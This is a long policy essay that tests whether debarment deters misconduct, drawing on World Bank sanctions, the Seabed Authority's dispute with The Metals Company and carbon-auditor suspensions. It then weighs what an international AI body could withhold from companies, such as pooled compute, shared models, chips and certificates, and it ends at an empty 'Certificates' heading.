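Losses elsewhere are whatever the ban costs the company outside bank-financed work, for example when a private customer walks away.

Take two imaginary firms, a road builder and a consultancy. Each has $100 million in yearly revenue and keeps 10% of it as profit. Each could gain $1 million by cheating on a tender, at a 10% risk of a three-year ban. Development banks finance 60% of the builder's revenue but only 2% of the consultancy's. If there are no losses elsewhere, the sums are:

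| | Builder | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from bank-financed work | $60 million | $2 million |
| Profit lost over three years | $18 million | $600,000 |
| Expected loss at a 10% chance of sanction | $1.8 million | $60,000 |
| Gain from cheating | $1 million | $1 million |

The ban deters the builder but not the consultancy. With these numbers, it deters only firms that get more than a third of their revenue from bank-financed work. Catching more cheats would not deter the consultancy, because even a certain ban would cost it less than it gained by cheating. At a 10% chance of sanction, to be deterred, the consultancy would have to expect more than $9.4 million in losses elsewhere, almost a full year's profit.

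These figures are only illustrative. The builder would probably lose more than $18 million, because it would still have to pay for idle machines and might go bankrupt. A firm that can quickly move its engineers to other projects would lose less.

Delay also weakens the threat. The Sanctions Board's ban on the Turkish company Aktif came about ten years after the tender. If the builder discounts future losses by 8% a year, a ban ten years away has an expected cost of only about $830,000, which makes cheating profitable. And the person who pays the bribe may not have the company's interests in mind. A sales manager can collect a bonus for winning the contract and leave long before INT asks for the invoices.

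### Real figures for the test

Nobody knows how likely a company that cheats is to be sanctioned, because the amount of cheating that goes unnoticed is unknown. The small share of complaints that become cases is a poor guide to this, since many complaints don't involve misconduct that INT can punish.

The chance of being sanctioned surely varies with the kind of misconduct. Søreide and colleagues report that fraud featured in 86% of the World Bank's debarment cases from 2007 to 2013, corruption in 14% and collusion in 9%, with some cases involving more than one. They attribute the gap mainly to how hard each is to investigate. INT can check a forged certificate with the office that supposedly issued it, while a cash payment to an official may leave no trace. An estimate of 10% might therefore be far too high for a careful briber.

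The size of the market can be estimated from the Bank's $250 billion in active investment project financing. If a typical project takes five to seven years to spend its money, borrowers spend roughly $35 billion to $50 billion a year. Some of this pays for salaries, training and grants, so the yearly value of contracts must be lower. A debarred company can also lose contracts funded by the other four banks in the cross-debarment agreement.

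This is a large market, but the test depends on how much of each company's revenue comes from it. That is hard to find out because companies usually report revenue by region or line of business, not by who financed the customer. But in 2010 the World Bank worried that cross-debarment could close some firms down, which suggests that some depend heavily on this market.

The accounting networks are probably at the other extreme, because they sell audits and tax advice to private companies. The World Bank debarred three PwC firms in March. It also debarred EY Kenya for 30 months over work in Somalia (World Bank, 2024). A manufacturer in Nairobi may not like that its auditor cheated on a Somali project, but it can keep hiring the firm.

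### What bans did to companies in Brazil

Brazil has its own system for barring companies from public contracts, and a law that took effect in 2014 made it stricter. *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment in Public Procurement* (Szerman, 2022) matched establishments that Brazilian authorities debarred from 2014 to 2016 with similar ones that had not been debarred, and compared how the two groups changed around the time of the ban.

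On average, debarment was associated with a 47.7% fall in the number of employees, and debarred establishments were 15.1 percentage points more likely to leave the formal sector. Their workers' yearly earnings fell by about 22%, mostly because some lost their jobs. Those who stayed employed lost very little.

Szerman considers three explanations for the harm: fines, a damaged reputation and the loss of public contracts. Fines were too small to account for much of it, and some establishments paid none. Lost contracts fit the evidence best. Debarred establishments bid for and won fewer federal contracts, and the ban did the most harm to those that depended heavily on the government.

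To isolate the effect of reputation, Szerman looked at people who had left a company before its debarment. They could not lose their jobs there, but a new employer might still hold the connection against them. Their earnings fell by about 12%, but this estimate is less precise, and Szerman concludes that reputation played a secondary role. Earlier Brazilian research by Colonnelli and Prem is consistent with this. They found that corrupt firms named in government audits, but not necessarily punished, grew in both sales and employment after the audit.

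If this holds more widely, most of the harm comes from losing the contracts that the ban covers, and bad publicity won't do much to deter a firm like the consultancy. But a World Bank ban probably does less harm, typically, than a Brazilian one, which shuts a company out of every public body in its home country. A company banned by the Bank can still work for its own government.

The Brazilian figures might also overstate the harm. A company that starts to forge documents may already be in trouble, and matching cannot fully correct for this. Some businesses that disappeared may have reopened under a new tax number, which is one reason Szerman also tracked individual workers.

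### Losses outside the development banks

Anyone can read the World Bank's list of debarred companies, so a commercial lender or potential partner can check it before signing a contract. Some public lenders outside the 2010 agreement also apply the list. These outsiders decide for themselves how to react, and they can treat a company more harshly than the Bank does.

In September 2017 the Bank sanctioned five companies in SMEC, an Australian engineering group, over improper payments in Sri Lanka and Bangladesh and misrepresentations in bids in Sri Lanka and India. According to *One of the largest engineering players in aid to Asia was hit* (Cornish 2017), all five received sanctions of at least 30 months, but the Australian company was ineligible for only the first 12 months and the Indian one for only the first six. After that, they could bid again as long as they met their conditions. The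 two companies in Bangladesh and the one in Sri Lanka were ineligible for the full 30 months.

The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, immediately suspended payments under a $671,000 contract with SMEC while it reviewed the case. The contract was for advice on an electricity company in Sierra Leone. The agency also told its partners to sign no new contracts with SMEC. The World Bank, by contrast, let SMEC finish its existing work under closer supervision.

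Australia had much more at stake. Its foreign ministry had three current aid contracts with SMEC, worth more than A$300 million in total, and was still assessing the ban's effect when Cornish reported. The ministry said the misconduct did not appear to involve Australian aid money. SMEC pointed out that many of its other companies could still bid for development contracts.

SMEC's potential losses therefore depended heavily on how a few governments reacted. If Australia had cancelled its contracts, SMEC might have lost more from that than from the World Bank's ban. A company deciding whether to pay a bribe can hardly predict how governments will react. That uncertainty may frighten a cautious firm, but an optimistic one can easily ignore it.

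The Bank also passes its findings to national authorities, which can prosecute. A criminal conviction could hurt a company far more than a ban, but Søreide and colleagues say that authorities act on few of these referrals. They also warn that a company can lose national tenders before the Bank decides its case, because governments may lose confidence in a supplier once they learn it is under investigation.

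A World Bank sanction can spare a company some punishment at home. In 2013 Norway's Supreme Court decided not to impose a criminal penalty on Norconsult, a Norwegian engineering consultancy, in a foreign bribery case. According to Søreide and colleagues, one reason was that the World Bank had already taken extensive action against the company. The court also worried that Norconsult would probably be excluded from other public contracts, and that the combined effect might be disproportionate. The judges split three to two on this reasoning.

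It makes sense for a court to avoid punishing a company twice for the same bribe. But the deterrence test then has to include the avoided penalty as a saving. If a ban costs the imaginary consultancy $600,000 but saves it from a $2 million fine, the ban leaves it $1.4 million better off.

### Webmasters Kenya and its work at home

Webmasters Kenya has a large business that the World Bank's ban does not cover. The ban applies to the company and its director, James Ayugi, for at least five years, and ends only if they meet the Board's conditions (Munde 2026, *World Bank sanctions eCitizen director James Ayugi and his company*).

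INT put the improper benefit at $98,000, the pay budgeted in the Somali contract for two experts whom the company had named without asking them. If the chance of sanction was 10%, Webmasters would have had to expect a ban to cost it at least $980,000 for the expected loss to match that benefit. To lose that much over five years at a 10% profit margin, it would have needed almost $2 million a year in bank-financed work. Odongo puts the Somali contracts at hundreds of millions of shillings, or at least $1.5 million in total, and the projects ran over several years. The threat of a ban may therefore have been too weak, though the $98,000 probably overstates the gain, since the company presumably had to pay somebody to do the work.

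Webmasters' best-known work is eCitizen, through which Kenyans pay for more than 22,000 government services. Odongo reports that the private firms running the platform earned 1.45 billion shillings (about $11 million) in the year to June 2024. Webmasters' share is unclear, but the total is more than 30 times the $330,000 contract that involved the two experts.

Kenya was trying to loosen the company's hold on eCitizen before the ban:

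- In March, Kenya's Auditor-General recommended that Webmasters unconditionally hand over control of the platform, according to Tongola (2026), in *Hand over eCitizen platform to State*.
- In May the Treasury asked for public comments on draft regulations for managing eCitizen, as The Star's *Why Treasury wants eCitizen anchored in law* (2026) describes.
- The three-year contract of the consortium that includes Webmasters began on 25 May 2023, according to Citizen Digital's *Inside multimillion-shilling agreements, the private companies behind eCitizen*. It was therefore due to end about two weeks before the ban. It is unclear whether the government renewed it.

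In October the Treasury was still pushing for new regulations and a plan to run eCitizen, according to Githinji's *National Treasury pushes new regulations, plan to run e-Citizen*. On 30 November, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that the High Court had ordered the government to preserve all records of public money collected through eCitizen. The petitioner wants an explanation for about 9.4 billion shillings in transactions, but has cautioned that the figure is not evidence of theft.

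The Kenyan dispute is about who controls the platform and where the money went. None of it appears to be a response to the World Bank's ban, and it would probably have continued without the Somali case. If Webmasters loses eCitizen, that will be weak evidence that a ban causes losses elsewhere.

Kenya might also find it hard to drop Webmasters quickly. The Auditor-General found that the government relied too heavily on it and warned that the company's control created a single point of failure. A customer that dependent may keep a debarred supplier because it has no good replacement.

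### Governments and officials

The World Bank lends money to a government and makes it responsible for spending the money properly, but punishes the supplier when the money goes missing. Søreide and colleagues find reasons for this in the Bank's position, though they say it looks irrational at first.

The Bank has to lend to poor countries, many of which have corrupt officials, and it needs their governments to cooperate on schools, clinics and roads. Accusing a minister of theft puts that cooperation at risk. Companies are easier to punish because they are not the Bank's clients. The Bank can suspend or cancel a loan when a government tolerates corruption, but Søreide and colleagues say it seldom does. They also say these measures do not seem designed to identify the individual leaders responsible.

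The Bank does not sanction government officials for what they do in their official capacity, so punishing a corrupt official is mostly up to the official's own country, which may not want to act. In the EY Kenya case, for example, the misconduct included allowances for project officials. The Bank could exclude the firm that provided the allowances, but it had no similar way to remove the officials who received them.

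Søreide and colleagues want the development banks to put more pressure on governments. The banks could jointly refuse new loans until a country takes a corruption case through its own courts, so that the government could not turn to another lender. They could also tighten outside control over how an unreliable government spends its loans, or lend to more trustworthy city governments instead.

The Bank has tried something like this. It lent $100 million towards an oil pipeline from Chad to Cameroon, completed in 2003, on the condition that Chad's president spend the revenue only on agreed development needs. Søreide and colleagues concede that the strategy failed. Refusing loans also deprives ordinary people of services such as clinics, when it was officials who took the bribes. Some governments on the Bank's board, including rich ones, have also been reluctant to support stronger measures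 against corruption.

### Can bans make corruption worse?

Debarment removes a bidder, and many tenders already have few. Søreide and colleagues cite research by Atsushi Iimi on infrastructure projects financed by aid or development loans. Tenders averaged 6.2 bidders for roads, 5.2 for water and sewerage, and 4.6 for electricity. In most of the electricity and water tenders, only two or three firms competed. If the Bank debars one of three firms, the other two can charge more and will find it easier to agree on who wins.

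Søreide and colleagues then consider the case where the official running the tender is corrupt. Banning one supplier doesn't stop the official from demanding a bribe from the next. It may even increase the bribe, because weaker competition raises the winner's profit and leaves more to share. If the threat of debarment scares off most of the firms that would pay bribes, those that remain have more bargaining power. There might then be fewer corrupt deals, while the total amount stolen stays the same and the worst cases continue.

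If the official is honest, they argue, bribery was not a problem to begin with, and a ban only reduces competition.

This second half of the argument is weak. An honest official can still be fooled by a forged certificate or by bidders who fixed the price in advance. Most of the Bank's cases involve fraud, by Søreide and colleagues' own figures. The official may be unable to check whether a foreign builder completed a bridge on another continent, so a public list of firms that lied about such things is useful. Forgers also take contracts from honest firms, which may stop bidding if they keep losing, so banning forgers could eventually bring more competitors into the market.

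The first half is more convincing, especially for bribery in a small market. The World Bank had partly anticipated it in 2010, when management considered whether cross-debarment would have a "chilling effect" on bidders. Management thought cross-debarment would mostly put off firms with questionable practices, which would be a good result, and that other firms would improve their compliance systems to reduce the risk.

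That answers the worry that honest firms will be afraid to bid, at least if the sanctions process makes few mistakes. But the consulting firm that the Sanctions Board cleared had already been suspended for 33 months. It also leaves open what a corrupt official will do when only two bidders are left. Management wrote six years before Søreide and colleagues published their criticism, so it was not replying to them.

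Søreide and colleagues would still debar untrustworthy suppliers, but would have the Bank consider the effect on the market first. They see some promise in settlements, which can bring a reformed company back sooner, although it is hard to judge how well settlements work because the terms are secret. They also accept that the system has probably made many suppliers less willing to offer bribes.

Their last objection is that the Bank weakens national courts by refusing to rely on them. If people see that the Bank does not trust their courts, they may settle more disputes informally, sometimes with bribes. This effect is probably small, because most people in Dhaka or Nairobi have better evidence about their courts than the World Bank's list of debarred companies.

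### Evidence on deterrence

In 2016 Søreide and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether the Bank's sanctions reduced corruption or made markets fairer. A later study by McLean and colleagues examines who gets longer bans, not whether bans deter. There is therefore almost no direct evidence that World Bank sanctions deter.

Research on debarment elsewhere helps a little. Szerman mentions a theoretical model by Auriol and Søreide in which debarment curbs corruption under certain conditions, and work by Cerrone and colleagues on debarment reducing collusion in procurement auctions. Szerman found that a ban can badly damage a business that depends on public contracts. Severity is part of what deterrence requires, but the study did not measure whether the bans made other companies behave better.

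The World Bank's statistics cannot show whether debarment deters misconduct. In fiscal 2025, the Bank issued far fewer debarments that other banks could enforce than it did in fiscal 2018. Companies may have become more honest or better at hiding misconduct, or INT may have brought fewer cases.

The 2010 agreement would allow a better test of deterrence. It made a World Bank ban much more damaging for companies that worked for several of the five development banks, but barely changed the effect on those that worked only for the World Bank. If debarment deters cheating, cheating in the first group should have fallen relative to the second after 2010. Researchers would need to measure cheating independently of INT's choice of cases, for example by looking for suspiciously similar bids or prices far above the engineers' estimates.

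## Have other international bodies cut companies off?

At least one other international body has cut companies off. Starting in 2008, the board of the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN carbon-credit scheme, suspended several of the private auditors that checked its projects. The International Seabed Authority, which decides who may explore the deep ocean floor, can end a company's contract, but there is no sign that it ever has. It has not ended its contract even with a company whose parent is seeking American permission to mine without the Authority's approval. Both bodies can sanction companies by withholding something other than money, as an AI body probably would.

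### What the Seabed Authority controls

Most of the deep ocean floor lies beyond any country's jurisdiction. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls it "the Area" and treats its minerals as the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, manages them. Companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt and copper.

The system is small, with 31 exploration contracts held by 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that nobody can yet mine commercially under the Authority because its 36-member Council has not finished the rules. For now, the Authority can withhold only the exclusive right to explore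 an area of seabed and whatever chance that right gives a company of mining there later.

A mining company signs its contract directly with the Authority, whereas a World Bank contractor signs with a ministry. The company also needs a member state to sponsor it. Under Annex III of the Convention, that state must ensure, within its own legal system, that the company keeps to its contract.

### The power to end a contract

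Annex III, Article 18 gives the Authority three penalties:

- It can suspend a contractor's rights or end them altogether. The contractor must have committed "serious, persistent and wilful violations" of fundamental terms despite warnings, or ignored a final ruling by the body that settles disputes.
- For lesser violations, or instead of suspension or termination, it can impose a fine in proportion to the offence.

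Except in an emergency, the Authority cannot carry out these penalties until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its remedies in court. The World Bank, by contrast, usually suspends a company before hearing its side.

The Authority has even been unsure whether it may publish contractors' names. *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), an order of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), quotes a 2024 document by the Authority's expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission. The Commission had found no express legal basis for publicly naming contractors that merely responded poorly to its concerns. The World Bank's main sanction, by contrast, begins with putting the company's name on a public list.

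The Authority's simpler option is to refuse to extend a contract when it runs out. That option became important in July 2026.

### The Metals Company turns to the United States

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds its exploration rights through subsidiaries. One of them, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), signed a 15-year contract with the Authority in July 2011. Nauru, a Pacific island state that the tribunal calls Naoero, sponsors NORI, and Tonga sponsors a second subsidiary, Tonga Offshore Mining.

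In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters, under a 1980 US law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. The United States has joined neither the Convention nor the Authority, as Our Today notes. The Metals Company quickly filed the first application. Scoop's *Nauru, Metals Company revise deep sea mining agreement* reports that the company also dropped its plan to apply to the Authority in June for a mining licence, and said it would apply only under US rules.

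An American subsidiary applied in Washington, so NORI, which holds the contract with the Authority, can say that it has not applied itself. The World Bank can sanction a company's affiliates by name, but the Authority has to show that NORI itself broke its contract.

### Eight months to ask three questions

The Council of the International Seabed Authority (2025) responded that July by asking the Commission to look into possible breaches by contractors, including through "direct or indirect actions", and to report back in early 2026.

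In January 2026 the Authority's Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors. All of them replied, and none reported anything that might put it at risk of a breach. NORI also said that the Council's decision was unlawful and that the Secretary-General had no power to supervise contractors in this way.

The Commission then picked out two contractors for closer attention. On 16 March the Secretary-General sent NORI three questions, which ITLOS reproduces:

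1. Had it done anything, or did it plan to, that might help someone take seabed or minerals outside the Convention's framework?
2. Had it done anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights under the contract, or did it plan to?
3. Did any of this involve sharing its exploration data with outsiders?

The third question probably matters most in practice, because NORI has explored its area since 2011 and an applicant in Washington would find those years of data very useful.

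NORI didn't answer, and in April it asked what procedure the Commission was following and on what legal basis. The Commission's chair replied in May that the Commission was not in session and made decisions collectively, so she could not take a position alone. NORI sued in June, before the Authority had accused it of anything. The Tongan subsidiary brought a parallel case.

### What the judges ordered

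The cases were the first contested ones brought before the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. A company would very likely have sued if the Authority had tried to end its contract against its wishes, so the lack of earlier cases is decent evidence that the Authority had never tried.

The Convention bars the Chamber from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion. The Authority argued that sending questions was discretionary, and that the lawsuit was premature because nobody had established any facts or taken any decision. The judges accepted that they could not review the substance of the inquiry, but held that they could review whether the Authority followed due process, because it has no discretion over that.

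According to ITLOS's press release, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the judges ruled unanimously on 18 July that the Authority must follow due process in both the inquiry and the contract extension. It must also explain its procedure and questions well enough for NORI to answer meaningfully in a reasonable time. NORI had asked the judges to suspend the inquiry, but they let it continue. The order is provisional, and the Chamber has yet to decide whether the Authority treated NORI unfairly.

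The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions* (2026) presents the order as a victory for the rule of law. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* stresses that the order does not decide the merits. Both descriptions are right, though the company got much less than it asked for.

### The extension

NORI's contract was due to expire on 22 July 2026, and NORI had applied in January for five more years. The Authority could have let the contract lapse, which would have been far easier than proving a wilful violation under Article 18.

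Instead, the Commission found that the application met the usual criteria. It recommended approving it, along with German and Chinese applications, according to Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority's Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight*. The Council of the International Seabed Authority (2026) extended the contract on 20 July, two days before the deadline.

Greenpeace International (2026) complained that the Council had rewarded the company despite its ties to unlawful American mining plans. The complaint is fair as a matter of policy, but the Authority had formally promised the judges that it would keep the extension separate from the inquiry. After a year the inquiry had produced no findings, so the Council had little it could lawfully use against NORI. If the Commission had met more often or asked its questions sooner, the Council might have had a real choice.

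### Where the matter stands

The inquiry continues, and Greenpeace International says the Council set no clear deadline for it.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has certified the company's application for an exploration licence, a step towards granting it. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September and accuse the agency of withholding documents that the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both the exploration licence and a permit for commercial mining (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The company's shares rose 13% that morning.

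In early December 2026 The Metals Company still has its contract with the Authority and may soon have an American permit too. It evidently values both, since its subsidiary went to court partly to protect the extension. This is probably because an American permit may not give the company secure ownership of what it digs up. The Convention's members have agreed not to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its rules, which could make the metal harder to process or sell in those countries. A later US government could also reverse the policy.

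Some of the Convention's standards may bind the United States too. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage are customary law, which applies even to states that never joined the Convention. On this view, a state that licenses mining on its own bears the responsibility alone. The Authority's Council could ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on such questions, and members discussed doing so in July, according to IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules*. An opinion would not stop NOAA from issuing a permit, but it might make buyers and investors more nervous.

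### Carbon auditors who lost their accreditation

The Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet part of their targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. A wind farm in India could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided. A private auditor had to approve each project before the scheme's Executive Board registered it, and an auditor had to confirm the cuts before the Board issued credits.

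The project's developer chose and paid the auditor, so a lenient auditor could hope for more customers. The Board's main defence was to accept reports only from auditors it had accredited. It could also send a team to check their offices and work.

The member governments wrote the suspension procedure into the scheme's rules. The Board had to review the auditor, find that it no longer met the standards and offer it a hearing. The Board could then recommend suspension to the yearly meeting of the Protocol's governments. The suspension took effect at once, without waiting for the meeting. Projects the auditor had already got registered kept their status unless the Board found significant deficiencies in the auditor's reports.

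DNV, a Norwegian company that handled more of the scheme's projects than any other auditor, was the first big auditor to lose its accreditation. The Board suspended it in November 2008, after a spot check found weaknesses in its internal reviews and in how it matched qualified staff to projects. DNV returned in February 2009. The British arm of SGS, a Swiss inspection company, was suspended from September to December 2009 for similar faults. In March 2010 the Board suspended the German auditor TÜV SÜD, which returned later that year, and partly suspended the Korea Energy Management Corporation.

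A suspended auditor could not submit new projects for registration. Developers had to wait or hire a rival, so suspensions also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong. It is unclear how much business the auditors lost. DNV also inspected ships, and SGS and TÜV SÜD had large inspection businesses outside carbon, so a few months without new carbon projects could hardly have threatened their survival.

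That is a small loss by the deterrence test from the World Bank's case. But the chance of getting caught was probably much higher than for a builder who pays a bribe in cash, because auditors had to send the Board their reports. The suspensions seem to have made the suspended firms correct their procedures, since they had to satisfy the Board to return. It is less clear that they deterred other firms. The Board suspended both SGS and TÜV SÜD within 16 months of DNV losing its accreditation.

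The Board's power also depended on demand for the credits. Much of that demand came from European companies that could use them to meet EU emission limits. When credit prices collapsed around 2012, few developers wanted new projects audited, and accreditation lost most of its value.

### The three bodies compared

| | World Bank | Seabed Authority | Clean Development Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
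| What does it withhold? | Contracts paid for by its loans | Exclusive rights to explore the seabed | Permission to audit carbon projects |
| Can the company get it elsewhere? | Not from the four partner banks for most longer bans, but other customers remain | Perhaps, from the United States | No, though the company can do other work |
| Must a state act? | Borrowing governments must award the contract to someone else | Member states decide through the Council, and a state must sponsor the company | The Board acts first, and governments decide afterwards |
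| Who reviews the decision? | The Sanctions Board, whose members the Bank appoints | An international court, before the penalty takes effect | The meeting of the Protocol's governments |

The Executive Board was the hardest of these bodies to bypass. Nobody else could issue the scheme's credits, so a suspended auditor had nowhere else to take its reports. The Seabed Authority seemed just as hard to bypass until 2025, because almost everyone assumed that a company needed its permission to mine the Area. Then a single large country outside the Convention cast doubt on that assumption. A debarred company can work for other customers without undermining the World Bank, which only needs to protect its own projects, whereas the Authority's purpose is to control all mining in the Area.

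States can also weaken enforcement against companies they are supposed to oversee. Nauru is supposed to make sure that NORI obeys its contract, but in Hamburg it took NORI's side and argued that the company had a right to know the case against it before the inquiry went further. Nauru may well have been right about the law, but a small country that hopes to earn money from a mining company is poorly placed to police it. The World Bank largely avoids this problem because it can debar a company without help from the company's home government.

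Review by a real court is the Authority's clearest advantage over the World Bank. NORI got a ruling on the fairness of the inquiry about six weeks after it filed its case, whereas a company that the World Bank suspends has no court to turn to. But Article 18 lets a company keep its contract while it litigates, even if the Authority has good evidence against it. The Executive Board's procedure fell between the two, because the auditor got a hearing first but then lost its accreditation immediately. That worked tolerably well for faults that a company could fix in three months, but none of the auditors' cases involved a company that denied everything and refused to change.

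## What could an international AI body withhold from a company?

An international AI body could try to withhold five things from a company that broke its rules: computing power from a shared pool, shared or restricted AI models, advanced chips, certificates that give access to markets, and information about testing and security. Shared computing power is most like the World Bank's money, because the body could cut a company off without help from any state. But the leading AI developers buy or build their own computing power, so the threat of losing access would mainly affect small companies.

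No such body exists, and none of the main proposals for one appears to include debarment on the World Bank's model. Most focus on states and leave them to deal with companies. The comparison with the Bank is therefore speculative, and it combines parts of these proposals in ways their authors did not suggest.

### Proposals that aim at states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country has adopted agreed minimum standards for AI and can enforce them. Other states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries.

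Shipping and aviation already work roughly like this. The International Maritime Organization audits its member states but has no power to enforce its standards. If a state falls short, ports in other countries can detain its ships or turn them away. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if the country doesn't meet international standards.

Such a system treats companies rather crudely because it certifies countries. A careful developer in an uncertified country would lose its foreign customers, while a reckless one in a certified country would keep its own unless its government stepped in. Trager and colleagues accept this partly because states with leading developers don't want foreign inspectors near their companies' secrets. The organisation could monitor companies directly, but only as a service to states that wanted it.

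*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) surveys four possible bodies. One would build scientific consensus, and another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A third, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or build advanced AI and distribute it. The fourth would give safety researchers computing resources and access to models. The paper suggests offering AI technology or computing power to persuade states to join, so states that stayed out would not receive what was offered.

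*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) explains why proposals target states rather than companies. States guard their control over their AI industries, so an international regulator that they would trust to regulate those industries directly "currently seems out of reach". Under O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and keep dangerous systems away from non-members. A state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to advanced hardware and software.

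Some proposals would give an international agency more power. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the hardware itself reports how much computation it performs to the agency, which agrees limits with member states and can later lower them. The limits take legal force in each state, so national law still binds the company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys several others:

- Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, alongside a chip agreement modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.
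- Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", with caps on computation, chip registries and offline licensing.
- Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty whose members could verify one another's compliance.

Offline licensing might come closest to debarment. If a chip needed a fresh licence every few months, whoever issued the licences could shut down a single company's machines. But the survey finds that these proposals all depend on technology that isn't yet good enough, and none has got past the concept stage or early negotiations.

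### Five things to withhold

A resource gives the body leverage over a company if the company would lose a lot without it and could not easily get it elsewhere. The five candidates differ widely in this respect:

| Resource | Who controls it in late 2026 | Could the body withhold it alone? | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute | Governments that run public supercomputers | Yes, if it owned or rented the machines | Start-ups and researchers |
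| Shared or restricted models | Developers and their home governments | Yes, if it ran the models itself | Firms that build products on other firms' models |
| Advanced chips | A few manufacturers and the states that license exports | No | Every large developer |
| Certificates | Standards bodies and certifiers | It could refuse one, but this would matter only if states or buyers required it | Firms that sell abroad |
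| Testing and security information | Developers, outside evaluators and government agencies | Only what it had gathered itself | Small developers |

### Pooled compute

An international body could withhold compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, if it controlled access to some. Suppose a group of states paid for a large data centre and let the body allocate time on it. A company would sign the body's terms to get an account. If the company then hid a dangerous test result, the body could close the account the same day.

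The body would release compute in installments, as the World Bank does with loan money, so a company could not take three years' worth at once and then break the rules. The body would have an advantage over the Bank because it would contract directly with the company rather than with a government that hires the company.

The main weakness is that the body's data centre would have to be in some country, and that country's government could order the operator to restore a local company's account to protect the company. The body would need a treaty that protected its data centre, much as the Bank's treaties protect its archives.

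Governments already run small pools of this kind. The EU's AI Factories give European start-ups and small firms free time on public supercomputers. When the programme opened to applications in 2025, a beginner could ask for up to 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip). More experienced firms could get up to 50,000 through a fast track, or more through a slower competition. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. It mainly serves researchers and teachers. Technology companies donate much of its computing power.

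Both schemes could easily exclude a user. Users accept terms of use, and operators can suspend an account that breaks them. Awards also expire after some months, so an operator can turn down the next application. But these schemes exist to give more people access to compute. Their terms deal mostly with how people use the machines, so a company that behaved badly on its own hardware might not break them.

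### Shared and restricted models

The body could also offer companies a powerful model that its members had built together or licensed from a developer. If the model ran on the body's own servers, the body could ban a company by closing its account, but a company that had been given a copy could keep using it after a ban. O'Keefe raises the same problem about states, which might leave the agreement and keep the shared models and chips.

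The body would also have to consider who else a ban would hurt. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative's models could find and fix security flaws in critical infrastructure. If the body banned a company that protected power grids, the company's customers would be easier to attack.

Developers decide who may use their most powerful models, and their governments can overrule them. In 2026 the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). If an international body offered its members an American model and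 enforced its bans by withholding access, the US government could probably remove that means of enforcement by cutting off the supply to all members at once.

Such a ban would barely affect leading developers, because they have their own models. It would threaten companies that build products, such as tools for reading medical scans, on top of someone else's model.

### Chips

Every large developer needs advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. O'Keefe reported in 2024 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML could build a type of machine needed to make them. The United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the whole supply chain. If these states refused to supply a company, it would have great trouble replacing its chips.

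But states would have to do the withholding, because an international body owns no chip factories and issues no export licences. It could only investigate a company, publish its findings and hope that states acted on them, as the International Maritime Organization does when it audits a state.

States can act against a single company. The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other parties that exporters may not supply with certain goods without a licence. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) notes that chip sellers and cloud providers probably already screen customers to comply with it. If the international AI body found that a foreign developer had lied about its safety tests, the United States could add the developer to the list, and suppliers could enforce the restrictions through those checks.

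This seems less likely to happen to the biggest developers. O'Keefe names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the leaders and counts them all as American. An export ban does not stop an American company from buying American chips for a data centre in Texas. The US government would need some other legal power to block the sale, and would have to be willing to use it against one of the country's most valuable companies.

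The United States also uses chips to bargain with other governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended using them to strike deals with countries that have not sided with Washington or Beijing. CNAS (2025), another think tank, wanted the United States to keep building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Because the United States benefits so much from deciding who receives chips, it probably won't let an international body decide for it. China is developing its own chip industry, so a ban by the United States and its allies would affect Chinese developers less over time.

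### Certificates

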